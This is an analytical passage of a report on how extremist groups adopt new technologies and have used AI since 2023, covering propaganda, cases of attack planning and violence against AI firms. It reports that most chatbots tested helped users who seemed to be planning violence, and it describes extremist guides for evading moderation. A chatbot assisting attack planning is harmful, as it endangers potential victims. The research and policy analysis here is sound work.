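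Even cautious groups copy what works for others. The September 11 attackers combined two familiar tactics, hijacking and suicide attack. Younger ISIS members used existing social media and encrypted messaging more aggressively than many of the group's opponents did. CSIS calls such groups "capable adopters" and observes that they tend to wait until a technology is commercially available, in common use, or proven by armies or companies.

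Violent movements can take up a new technology within a few years. In 2007 Fishman and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda and its associates still preferred web forums to the new social media sites. Three years later, Fishman recalls, the groups were moving to social media in earnest.

CSIS expects groups to treat AI the same way, relying on commercial models and open-source tools and benefiting gradually. That seems right about how groups will start. However, a group that first uses a chatbot in 2026 instead of 2023 still gets the 2026 model. Groups that started in 2023 have received every improvement since then automatically, which doesn't happen with rifles or bombs.

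### Suicide bombing and the capacity to adopt

Suicide bombing is cheap, but most violent groups have never used it. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Michael Horowitz tried to explain why by studying the tactic as an innovation, much as a business scholar would study a new manufacturing process.

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory holds that a group's ability to adopt an innovation depends on how much money it requires, which he calls financial intensity, and how much organisational capital it requires, meaning the ability to change doctrine, education and training. Suicide bombing requires little money, since by one widely cited estimate a bomb costs about $150. It requires a lot of organisational capital, because the group must find people willing to kill themselves, train them differently from members who are supposed to escape, and then replace them.

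Horowitz expected young groups to change their methods more easily. In an old group, some members owe their standing to expertise in the old methods, and more people can veto a change. The Provisional IRA, which formed in 1969, judged its operations partly by whether its own volunteers survived, and it never adopted suicide attacks. The Palestinian group Fatah, which specialized in hijackings and assaults, adopted them years after its younger rival Hamas.

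To test the theory, he began with 823 groups from 1968 to 2006 in a database run by RAND and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism. He dropped every group that had carried out only one attack or killed nobody, because some of them may barely have existed. That left 233 groups, of which 41 had used suicide bombing. He then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic changes the odds of an outcome when the others stay the same.

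Horowitz estimates that groups with religious aims had a 50 to 60 percent chance of adopting suicide bombing when they were up to five years old, 27 percent at fifteen years and 15 percent at twenty-two. For other groups, the chance was below 10 percent at every age, and age made no significant difference. Nationalist groups were no more likely than others to adopt it. That counts against the political scientist Robert Pape's argument that foreign occupation drives suicide bombing, which he based only on groups that used it.

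Horowitz thinks religion mattered because it connected groups across borders and gave them a common language for sharing methods. The data can't separate the effect of religion in general from that of Islam, since 69 of the 75 religious groups were Islamic and none of the other six adopted suicide attacks. Religion also wasn't necessary for adoption. The Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka without religious aims, carried out 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003, compared with 224 by all groups in the Middle East combined.

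Links to an experienced group also predicted adoption. Horowitz's estimate implies that a strong link to al-Qaeda multiplied the odds by about six, which would raise a 10 percent chance to about 40 percent. However, the multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 29.

The histories of particular groups make the effect more believable. Before al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, Osama bin Laden sent some of his senior operatives to learn from Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia group, despite the two groups' religious differences. Al-Qaeda already had money, weapons and committed members but lacked practical experience. Hamas probably learned in a similar way after Israel deported 415 Palestinians, mostly Hamas members, to Lebanon in 1992. Horowitz found that nearly every group that adopted suicide bombing by 2006 had a direct or indirect connection to another group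 that already used it. Most of these connections ran through Hezbollah or al-Qaeda.

Critics have mainly attacked the finding about age. Horowitz defined a group's age as the number of years between its founding and 2006, even if it adopted suicide bombing in its second year. A young group in his data is therefore also one that formed after the tactic became famous. Horowitz replies that the early adopters were mostly young too. Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations*, tried to correct the flaws they saw in his research design and concluded that suicide bombing doesn't support his theory. They think groups turn to it when facing enemies with much better technology. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and security scholars, they argued that size is a better measure of a group's flexibility than age. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings*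 offers another explanation, that the tactic appeals more in collectivist cultures.

None of these objections removes the evidence of links between groups, some of which comes from documented meetings and joint training. Groups may have sought out Hezbollah because they had already decided to use suicide bombing, but as Horowitz points out, they would not have needed help if the method were easy to learn from a distance.

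Adoption-capacity theory predicts that chatbots will spread easily through violent movements, because one member can start using a chatbot without anyone else changing anything. If a group wanted AI agents to choose targets, handle money or vet recruits, its commanders would have to give up some authority, and young groups with few officials would probably be the first to do so.

### Cheap, simple technologies

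In *Power to the People* (2020), the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that violent groups rarely use the most advanced technology of their time. They prefer things that are cheap, simple, portable, easy to buy and useful for many purposes, and they usually adopt them well after their invention. Her main examples are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction, and Russian revolutionaries had used it against the tsar by 1880.

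Cronin also distinguishes technologies that governments keep closed, such as nuclear weapons, from those that the public can buy and tinker with. AI now fits both categories, because companies keep their best models on their own servers while open-weight models circulate freely.

Her theory is compatible with Horowitz's, even though suicide bombing is cheap and needs little equipment and fewer than one in five of the groups he analysed had adopted it. Suicide bombing requires a group to change how it works more than dynamite or rifles do. A technology should therefore spread fastest when it costs little and doesn't require a group to reorganise.

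### Whether larger and better-connected groups kill more

Asal and Rethemeyer (2008), in *The Nature of the Beast*, used the same database as Horowitz and found that groups were more lethal if they were larger, held territory or had more connections to other groups. Ideology also predicted lethality, but a group's age, support from a state, and the wealth and politics of its home country did not.

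Many groups in the database never killed anyone. In *Dilettantes, Ideologues, and the Weak* (2008), Asal and Rethemeyer found that leftist, anarchist and environmentalist groups were far less likely to kill than religious ones. Larger groups and those with more allies were more likely to kill. The database includes only organisations that had used or threatened violence, so the results are not evidence about the much larger number of peaceful religious or environmental groups.

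Michael Horowitz and Philip Potter found in *Allying to Kill* (2014) that allied groups carry out deadlier attacks, and that a strong, well-connected ally helps more than a marginal one.

Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, reached a somewhat different conclusion from attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2008. As groups grow and gain experience, they attack more often, but their attacks do not become more severe. In the formula that Kempkey and colleagues use, that would raise the attempt rate without changing severity. The two findings may not conflict, since a group can grow without gaining allies, but they have different implications for AI. If growth mainly brings more attacks, a tool that lets ten people do the work of fifty might lead to more attacks of the usual severity. If allies' expertise is what makes attacks more severe, a chatbot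 that supplied some of that expertise might make each attack worse.

This research supports the view that a test on isolated novices will underestimate organised groups, but less strongly than it appears to. A group of a thousand will usually kill more people than a group of ten even if its members learn nothing from one another, and a group may attract allies because it is already deadly. The links in the data are also between armed organisations, some of which trained together. Strangers on a forum are much less closely connected, and none of these studies measures what that kind of connection adds.

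### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had more money and scientific talent than almost any other violent group, so it is a good test of what a movement can do with both. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the group's weapons programmes by interviewing former members, some of them on death row. Several prisoners, including the head of the biological programme, did not take part, and the others sometimes contradicted one another.

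Aum began in 1984 as a yoga school in Tokyo. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was an acupuncturist with very poor eyesight who later took the name Shoko Asahara. In 1985 a magazine published a photograph in which he seemed to levitate, and many people came to him hoping for similar experiences. Danzig and colleagues put the group at about 35 followers in 1986, 1,300 in 1987 and 4,000 at the end of 1989. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* estimates about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. The group claimed another 30,000 to 50,000 in Russia.

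Aum's recruiters ran yoga and meditation classes on university campuses and worked through the group's computer shops, bookshops, noodle restaurants and radio broadcasts from Russia. Several recruits had scientific training. Hideo Murai, a physicist, had done research at Kobe Steel. Seiichi Endo was a graduate student in virology, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a newly qualified doctor. Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. According to staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), he reportedly joined because Aum had better laboratories than his university. Danzig and colleagues instead describe a conversion in which a friend took him to a meditation hall and he felt himself leave his body.

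Aum also recruited people for their access. The Senate staff found that it sought out soldiers, police officers and employees of defence contractors. Some of them helped burgle companies whose technology Aum wanted.

Japanese officials estimated Aum Shinrikyo's assets at more than $1 billion. Members who took vows gave up everything they owned, and other followers paid about $20 for a small bottle of bathwater used by the group's leader, Shoko Asahara, or $10,000 a month for headgear meant to match their brain waves to his. One town reportedly paid the group $9.2 million to leave. Aum also owned ordinary businesses, including a computer retailer, a fitness club, a babysitting firm and a tea plantation in Sri Lanka, and it bought land through a front company. Its foreign contacts helped it buy a military helicopter and rifles from the former Soviet Union. Although most of its members were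 probably Russian, Japanese members held all the senior posts.

The violence began after a follower died by accident during a religious exercise in 1988. Asahara, who was applying for the group to be legally recognized as a religion, had the body burned in secret. A few months later his lieutenants strangled one of the dead man's friends, who wanted to leave the group. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer representing members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Nakagawa became depressed after taking part in the Sakamoto murders, and Asahara shut him in a tiny cell for a month with recorded sermons playing day and night. Nakagawa told the interviewers that the confinement had built up his trust in Asahara.

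Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, and 24 followers stood for Japan's parliament in February 1990. The campaign cost about $7 million, and he received 1,783 votes out of roughly 500,000. He decided that ordinary people were not worth saving, and the group began trying to make biological weapons soon afterward.

Aum's biological programme failed completely. The group released material several times between 1990 and 1993 and apparently harmed nobody, including members who were exposed to it. Bleek thinks the group probably never obtained a dangerous strain. Endo, who ran the programme, had little practical experience with bacteria. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum's chemists made sarin, a nerve agent, though never in the quantities the group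 wanted.

Aum's organisation made these problems worse. A small inner circle did most of the sensitive work, which kept the programmes secret but deprived them of other members' skills. The group also insisted on making things it could have bought more quickly. Asahara controlled the money and the decisions without understanding the science, and his followers spent time on laser weapons, earthquake machines and a plan to mine uranium in Australia. Patchy police interest still set the group back. In 1990, when officers arrested several leaders over a land purchase, the group feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

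On March 20, 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyō released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital. A sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto the year before had killed eight. The Senate staff concluded that Aum carried out the subway attack because sympathisers in the armed forces had warned it of a planned police raid. The police raided Aum's buildings two days after the attack, and between 80 and 90 percent of its members left, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

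A month after Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, the Oklahoma City bombers killed about thirteen times as many people using a conventional bomb and spending a fraction of what Aum had spent. This helps explain why most groups keep to simple weapons. But Danzig and colleagues don't find Aum's failures reassuring, because the group kept trying after repeated accidents and setbacks, and Nakagawa, one of its members, believed it would have reached mass production within a few more years.

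AI would probably have eased Aum's choice between secrecy and skill, because a group with a capable model on its own computers can ask about an unfamiliar field without recruiting anyone new. On the other hand, better advice is of little use to a group that ignores the evidence it already has, and Aum went ahead with its attacks although its own tests had given little sign that its biological material worked. Aum also needed land, equipment and chemicals, and its work sometimes attracted attention. In 1993 neighbours of one building complained about a foul smell, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

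### Commercial drones

Drones are probably the best recent example of Cronin's pattern. In 2013 the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, one of the first drones that a beginner could fly easily. By late 2016 ISIS fighters were attacking with modified hobby drones around Mosul in Iraq. Other groups have since found different uses for drones. Pakistan-based Lashkar-e-Taiba used one in 2023 to carry one of its members into Punjab, according to CSIS. Hezbollah has built drones into a much larger military organisation.

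The best figures on how quickly drone attacks can grow are for Mexican cartels, which are criminal rather than ideological groups. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that cartel drone attacks increased about twentyfold between 2020 and 2021, then roughly doubled each year, assuming the second half of 2023 was like the first. The first increase was so large partly because there were almost no attacks in 2020. Still, the cartels went from experimenting with drones to using them routinely in about two years, much faster than suicide bombing spread in the 1980s.

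Horowitz's theory would explain the rapid adoption of drones by how little a group has to change to use them. A pilot can stand far from the target, so the group doesn't lose a member with each attack, and the manufacturer has made the aircraft easy to fly. Cartels also have plenty of money and face armed rivals who adopt whatever works.

Skilled people still matter once the other side learns to defend itself. Ukrainian counterintelligence has reportedly investigated whether people linked to the cartels trained in Ukraine's International Legion. If they did, the training would have been useful mainly for dealing with jamming and other defences, because the cartels already knew how to carry out simple attacks. Groups have tended to buy the basic tool off the shelf and, where they can, learn the harder skills from people with combat experience.

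AI could follow the same path. Many groups would get the basic benefits from an ordinary chatbot at about the same time, while harder uses, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, would depend on a smaller number of experienced people. However, better models may also take over some of the difficult parts. Drone pilots have to learn how to avoid jamming, but an AI agent might find a way past a network's defences without its user knowing how.

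### What changes when the technology is software

The table compares the technologies by the two demands in Horowitz's theory. The ratings are rough judgements, and those for AI are partly guesses.

| Technology | Money needed | Organisational change | Spread among violent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite and Kalashnikov rifles | Low | Low | Very wide |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | 41 of the 233 groups that Horowitz analysed |
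| Aum's chemical and biological weapons | High | High | Very rare |
| Commercial drones | Low | Low to moderate | Wide within a few years |
| Chatbots | Very low | Very low | Probably very wide |
| AI agents that run part of a group's operations | Low to moderate | Probably high | Too early to say |

Unlike the earlier technologies, software can be copied, so a group that wants a hundred copies of an open-weight model needs to download it only once. To get a hundred rifles or drones, it has to buy or build each one, and sellers, customs officers and informers may notice. Governments have relied heavily on watching materials, which works badly for software because there are no materials to watch.

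Software also weakens two of the reasons for caution. A failed experiment with a language model usually wastes only a few hours and leaves no wreckage, and members can test it at home without strangers seeing or hearing anything. But simple weapons already work, and that reason still applies. Someone who can kill with a car doesn't need AI, and most attackers would need a clear advantage from AI before they tried anything complicated.

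Personal contact may matter less too. Al-Qaeda had to send people to Hezbollah because practical knowledge was hard to write down. A volunteer who adapts a model can publish it, and the users don't need to meet the volunteer or trust one another. Horowitz's two hubs took years to pass on suicide bombing, but a popular model can reach thousands of people in a day. If personal contact does matter less, analysts who look for AI skills by tracking alliances between armed groups will miss much of the spread. They would do better to watch the places where people share models, though nearly all of those people have no connection to violence.

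AI differs most from earlier technologies when the harm happens entirely on computers, as with propaganda, fraud and cyberattacks. Software is most of what an attacker needs for these, so the history of bombs and rifles is a poor guide. In a physical attack, AI can only give advice or guide a weapon. Somebody still has to acquire the weapon, get it to the target and go through with the attack, so the older evidence should be more relevant.

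Groups also have to choose between closed and open-weight AI models. A company that sells a closed model can record what its users ask, notice patterns and inform the police, so using one carries some of the risk of exposure that makes groups reluctant to test weapons. Running an open-weight model on the group's own computer avoids that risk. Relying on open models was a serious handicap when they were much worse, but the gap is now small, and a group that can afford the hardware loses very little by using one.

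## What ideological movements have done with AI, and against AI companies, since 2023

Horowitz's theory suggests that violent movements would adopt chatbots quickly. Their use of chatbots for propaganda since 2023 fits that prediction. There is less evidence of chatbots being used in attacks, and most of it concerns people acting alone. Since April 2026, police have also investigated violence against people who build or support AI, which the attackers apparently did not need AI to carry out.

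### Propaganda

In 2023 Tech Against Terrorism analysed an archive of more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated extremist content. ISIS supporters shared Arabic guides to using AI generators securely. People working on pro-ISIS media used speech-recognition software to turn leaders' messages into transcripts in several languages. Far-right propagandists shared advice on making images that moderators would miss.

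For *AI Caliphate* (2024), Meili Criezis collected 286 AI-generated or AI-enhanced pro-ISIS images from sites such as Instagram and Pinterest and sorted them by theme. Of the violent images, 77 percent targeted groups that ISIS regards as outsiders. About 63 of the 286 (22 percent) seemed designed to get past automated moderation. *Weapons of Mass Hate Dissemination* (Borgonovo et al., 2024) describes far-right Telegram channels whose only purpose was to make and spread AI images. The channels held about 8,000 of them, many racist, antisemitic or in praise of Nazism.

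These numbers are less significant than they seem. If an image takes 30 seconds to make, one person could produce 8,000 in about 67 hours. All three teams also searched where they expected to find extremists, so their percentages apply to the material they collected and may not hold for extremist material in general. A count of images also doesn't measure how many people saw them or changed their minds because of them.

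Individual examples show more clearly what AI is used for. Saltman and Gilmour describe videos in Indonesia that recreate the dead Bali bombers calling for more attacks, and an edit of the Christchurch attacker's livestream that covers the victims with cartoon characters, which helps it evade detection. After an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan, in May 2024, a video appeared with a synthetic newsreader reporting it. CSIS points out that a synthetic presenter has no real face that police could recognise. ISIS's Afghan branch has reportedly run AI courses for its propaganda staff since 2023, and American legislators have heard that both ISIS and al-Qaeda hold AI workshops for supporters, according to Klepper (2025), in *Making nightmares into reality*. The workshops and guides matter because they let many people use a method that one person worked out, which is a small example of what a network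 adds.

*How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) compared real propaganda with articles that GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote to make the same claims. The real articles came from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran. More than 8,000 Americans stated how far they agreed with each claim. About 24 percent agreed without reading an article, about 47 percent after reading the original propaganda, and about 44 percent after reading GPT-3's version. When a person improved the instructions and threw out the weak articles, the AI versions were at least as persuasive as the originals.

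Current models write far better than GPT-3, so the experiment probably understates what AI can now do. But Goldstein and colleagues measured people's opinions about foreign policy immediately after they finished reading, and those are much easier to shift than willingness to join a violent movement. The result suggests that AI can replace a propagandist's labour, which helps a movement a great deal if it lacks writers or translators, but much less if plenty of people already see its material and nearly all of them dislike it.

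### Chatbots in the planning of attacks

Police and prosecutors have described several cases in which attackers or would-be attackers used a chatbot. Most of these accounts are allegations, and few details are public.

| Case | Alleged use of AI | What AI is known to have added |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025: a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel | Research for the attack, with ChatGPT | Quicker research. OpenAI said the answers were already public |
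| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025: a 16-year-old allegedly stabbed three girls at school | Help with a manifesto | Some of the text he sent to a newspaper |
| Palm Springs, California, May 2025: a bombing at a fertility clinic | Research on explosives | Quicker research, with no sign that the plan depended on it |
| Israel, May 2025: a plan for a knife attack at a police station | Help with planning | Unknown |
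| Long Island, New York, June 2025: the arrest of a man accused of making seven explosive devices | Help with making them | Unknown, though prosecutors treat it as real help |
| Delhi, November 2025: a bombing whose main suspect had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch | Instruction, from ChatGPT and YouTube | Unclear, because he also had the videos |

None of these cases establishes whether the attacker could have managed without AI. To find out, an investigator would need to know what the person would have done with an ordinary search engine, which a chat log can't show.

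Coincidence also explains part of the pattern. The Pew Research Center found that 34 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT by 2025. If attackers were typical adults, about a third of American attackers that year would have used it even if it didn't help them plan attacks. The share should be higher because attackers tend to be young. Finding a chatbot on a suspect's phone will soon be as unremarkable as finding a search history. Investigators need to look for a plan that changed after the suspect got advice from the chatbot.

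In 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *Killer Apps*, a test of how ten leading chatbots responded to users who appeared to be planning violence. Eight typically helped, and nine failed to reliably discourage the user. Like the earlier benchmarks of extremist requests, the test measured compliance, not uplift. But the results mean that chatbots' refusals can't be the main reason so few cases are known.

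CSIS gives a better explanation for the small number. Untrained attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and a chatbot can't practise for them or keep them calm. CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, and warns that even a modest improvement matters when a capable group already carries out many attacks. If a movement attempts 200 attacks a year, raising its success rate from 10 to 12 percent means four more successful attacks, though the same improvement will usually change nothing for a lone attacker who tries once.

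The Delhi suspect has the clearest ties to a transnational organisation. The other cases mostly support the worry that AI lets less capable individuals carry out attacks, and they provide little evidence about organised groups. This may partly be because American and Finnish police search phones and publish court papers, while an insurgent unit in the Sahel that used AI to translate a manual would leave no court record. The table would therefore miss a group like Brobst's hypothetical machine gun crew.

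### Violent networks with no clear ideology

An FBI official said that the Palm Springs bomber, who died in the explosion, held nihilistic ideas. The FBI categorises such people as nihilistic violent extremists. Its definition, as quoted by CSIS, covers people who commit crimes in pursuit of political, social or religious goals that come mainly from hatred of society and a wish to make it collapse. This stretches the idea of an ideology, since a wish for collapse may be the only goal these people share.

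The best-known example is 764, an online network that a teenager in Texas started in 2021. Its members befriend children on gaming and chat platforms, then blackmail them into harming themselves or producing sexual images. Members' status depends on how much harm they have caused. Some also encourage violence outside the network. In 2025 the FBI had about 250 investigations into 764 and similar networks, with cases in every field office.

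764 fits this report's definition of an online community, and its members have done serious harm, but it began before ChatGPT and didn't need AI. AI could give its members convincing false identities, fluent conversation in a victim's own language, and fabricated images for blackmail, the last of which connects 764 to the trade in abusive image models. These would let a single abuser approach more children, but the harm would still be far below the thresholds in the company frameworks.

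CSIS worries about nihilistic extremists for a different reason. Most violent groups have supporters they don't want to kill, which gives them a motive to avoid biological weapons. People who hate society as a whole have no such supporters. This argument about motive is sound, and Aum Shinrikyo is a precedent for it, but Aum had laboratories, money and trained chemists. 764, a network of teenagers who seek status by hurting other children, has none of these and little of the patience a weapons programme requires. For now, 764 is much better evidence that frameworks overlook severe harm to individuals than that they overlook a route to catastrophe.

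### What AI companies find on their own services

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports about people they have caught misusing their models. The table sorts the main cases from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) and Google's *AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025).

| Type of actor | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
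| Governments and people working for them | Russian and Chinese influence operations; accounts with apparent links to the Chinese government asking for help with surveillance proposals | North Koreans who obtain remote jobs by fraud; a Chinese campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure | Chinese, Iranian, North Korean and Russian hackers |
| Criminals | Scam operations in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria | Extortion of at least 17 organisations; a ransomware seller; romance scams | Sellers and buyers of AI tools for cybercrime |
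| Violent ideological movements | No main case | No main case | No main case |
| Diaspora, religious or non-commercial online groups | No main case | No main case | No main case |

These reports may be weaker evidence than they seem for the view that frameworks should concentrate on states and criminals. All six planning cases in the earlier table came from police, prosecutors or journalists, although several involved a leading company's chatbot. The companies either didn't notice or dealt with the users without publishing a case. OpenAI's investigators look largely for networks of accounts working together, like those run by scammers and propaganda offices, and a single user who asks alarming questions for a week doesn't fit that pattern.

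The companies also can't see what people do with models they run on their own computers. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models available for download from the hosting site Hugging Face on May 26, 2026.

This could make the reports misleading about trends as well as totals. Suppose the members of a movement use AI 1,000 times in a month, 400 of them through one company's chatbot, and the company detects a quarter of those, or 100. A year later the members use AI 2,000 times a month, but guides to using AI securely have led them to do 85 percent of that on private machines. The other 300 uses go through the company's chatbot, and it detects 75. Its count has fallen by a quarter while the movement's use of AI has doubled.

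The numbers are invented, and movements may be lazier than this. Many extremists presumably still use whatever chatbot is on their phone, as the Las Vegas attacker did. But the companies' silence about violent movements is only weak evidence that those movements make little use of AI.

### How much the use of AI has mattered

On the more worried reading of this record, a great many extremists took up AI within a year of ChatGPT's release and teach each other to use it, AI can write persuasive propaganda, and attackers now routinely consult chatbots. On the calmer reading, the uses are scattered and mostly trivial. Klepper describes militant groups as experimenting with AI without being sure what to do with it, and a former CIA officer told him that its advanced uses remain "aspirational" for them. As of April 2025, Saltman and Gilmour had seen no full use of AI to carry out an attack. CSIS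 points out that most extremist propaganda fails, since most people who see it reject it and the groups' brutality often repels potential recruits.

The two readings differ mainly over which facts matter. Nobody seriously disputes that propaganda has become much cheaper to make. Whether cheaper propaganda brings in more recruits is unknown, because none of the studies followed an audience. Saltman and Gilmour call for the missing research, a comparison of what violent groups achieve with and without AI.

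The calmer reading seems to describe the first three years better, at least for effects, but it is a poor guide to the next three. Nearly all the studies and planning cases above date from 2025 or earlier, when models gave worse advice and could do much less on their own. People also tend to try the easy uses of a technology first, so the early record would be full of memes and translated speeches whether or not anything worse followed. The strongest reason to expect something worse is CSIS's argument that AI lets small groups do work that used to require large ones. A movement that commits fraud to raise money gains more from this than one that carries out attacks, because software can do nearly all the work of fraud, while an attack still needs people to buy materials and carry it out.

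### Violence against people who build or support AI

At about 3:30 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It hit a security gate and injured nobody, according to SFist (2026), a local news site. Less than an hour later, authorities allege, a 20-year-old man from Texas arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn it down (Rodriguez, Associated Press). Prosecutors say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He had written online that the race to build advanced AI would probably lead to human extinction.

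Federal prosecutors say the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home travelled to San Francisco intending to kill the OpenAI CEO, Courthouse News reported. They charged him with attempting to damage property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. In May he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. His public defender says he was suffering from acute psychosis and accuses prosecutors of turning a vandalism case into one that could bring a life sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. In June police were looking for a woman they thought might have helped him, who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). Neither court had tried him by July 8, when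 a judge set the state preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. Neither was hurt. The attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson had supported a data centre in his district a few days earlier. Local opposition to such projects was already widespread, but this was the first time it had turned violent, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026). Police described the shooting as isolated and targeted, and the FBI joined the investigation. CBS News reported in April that police had not identified a suspect.

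Neither case shows that a movement did anything. The California defendant may have acted alone and while ill, and nobody knows who fired the shots in Indianapolis. SFist reported that PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, told the authorities that the defendant was not a member but had posted several times on its chat forum two years earlier. A few old posts on a public forum would score close to zero on Zhang's two scales for lone offenders. If police find that someone helped the defendant, the score would rise for that person's involvement, but this would not show that PauseAI was involved.

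Peaceful opposition is much larger than violent opposition. Stop the AI Race had recently demonstrated outside OpenAI and Anthropic without violence. In Indianapolis, organisers with the Black Church Coalition warned councillors, including Gibson, that they would face a fight at the next election if they ignored residents' objections to data centres, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026). Ordinary democratic politics of this kind often works. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion worth of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between March and June 2025.

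Tempers have still worsened. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that local officials have received threats over data centres and that police have arrested residents at public meetings. The threats and arrests need separate treatment, because threatening an official is a crime, while a resident may have been arrested only for refusing to stop talking.

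### The argument that AI creates grievances

In *Stop the Machines* (2025), Mauro Lubrano traces anti-technology extremism from the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months of their campaign in 1811, to present-day networks. He distinguishes material grievances about lost work and inequality, ontological grievances about losing one's identity or control over one's life, and existential grievances about a threat to humanity or nature. He finds these grievances mainly among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists, who combine environmentalism with racial nationalism.

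In 2026, the *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, published an extension of this argument to AI. It holds that AI, besides giving attackers a tool, changes the conditions in which people become violent, whether or not they ever use it, and that it will do so well beyond Lubrano's three milieus. Most research on AI and terrorism treats AI as a tool for attackers.

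The argument starts with people whom AI has harmed, or who believe it has. They may have lost a job, had a benefits claim refused by an algorithm, or watched a relative become ill after long conversations with a chatbot. No identifiable person decided to harm them, because engineers designed the system months earlier without knowing they existed. The argument's term for this is the accountability gap. Courts, regulators and welfare systems adapt more slowly than AI spreads, so the injured find nobody who will put things right. A few of them then settle on a visible stand-in for the system, such as a chief executive, a councillor or a building.

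Fear of extinction is a little different because the harm has not happened yet. Someone who believes that a catastrophe is close and that governments won't prevent it may conclude that they have a duty to stop particular people or projects. The writings attributed to the California defendant would fit this pattern if the allegations are true and his illness doesn't better explain his actions.

Hundreds of millions of people have such grievances, and almost none of them attack anyone. If 200 million people feel wronged or endangered by AI and four have turned violent, that is one in 50 million. The *Sentinel* argument allows for this, since it treats grievance only as a necessary condition, on top of which the usual routes into violence operate. But a necessary condition that common is nearly useless for finding attackers, though it might help a government decide which policies would reduce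 anger or which officials need protection.

One of the theory's own precedents also fits it poorly. In 2020 people destroyed about 90 mobile phone masts in Britain because they believed that 5G signals were spreading COVID-19. The harm was imaginary, so no regulator or court could have remedied it. The case shows that perceived harm is enough to produce attacks on infrastructure, but it also suggests that better accountability would not prevent every attack. The theory would also predict less violence where opponents of data centres win as often as they have in the United States, because people can see that lawful routes are open. Two incidents with unproven motives are not enough to test that prediction.

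The theory's policy advice seems sounder than its predictions. The advice is not to treat scepticism about AI as a sign of extremism, because people who conclude that nobody will listen are more likely to give up on lawful methods. Dieter Rucht's comparison of anti-nuclear movements supports this. Governments that talked to opponents early and made concessions avoided the worst escalation, while those that met protest with force often faced sabotage.

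Others see a threat that is already more organised. Jordyn Abrams, a researcher at George Washington University, told WDBO and other reporters that data centres have become a target for extremists with a mixture of anti-technology, anti-government and environmental motives. Older campaigns show that a small militant fringe can sustain sabotage for years. The Earth Liberation Front, a loose network of environmental saboteurs, carried out 239 significant arsons or bombings between 1995 and 2010, or about 15 a year. AI companies have not faced attacks on that scale.

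### Insiders who act from conviction

The same *Sentinel* argument includes people who work inside the companies, such as workers angry about pay or automation. In April 2026 a fire at a warehouse in Ontario, California, caused an estimated $500 million in damage, and prosecutors accuse an employee of starting it over low wages. He did not mention AI, so the case illustrates the damage an angry insider could do but is not evidence about anger at AI.

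The other kind is an AI researcher who comes to believe that the company is building something catastrophic. There is no documented case of such a person committing or planning violence. The argument for expecting one rests on a comparison with Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who leaked American government secrets. A leaker assumes the public will force a correction once it knows the facts. A researcher who thinks disaster is near and irreversible may not believe there is time for that, so might prefer sabotage.

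Disenchanted insiders have resigned and spoken out. Perfil's *Renunció un referente de seguridad de OpenAI y cuestionó el rumbo* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had overseen reports on the risks of OpenAI's most advanced models, left in October 2026 after three and a half years and publicly criticised the company's direction. Resigning and speaking out is the lawful equivalent of the insider threat described in the theory, and it is good evidence against the idea that safety concerns naturally lead to violence. People who work on AI safety also tend to know colleagues, journalists and legislators who will listen to them.

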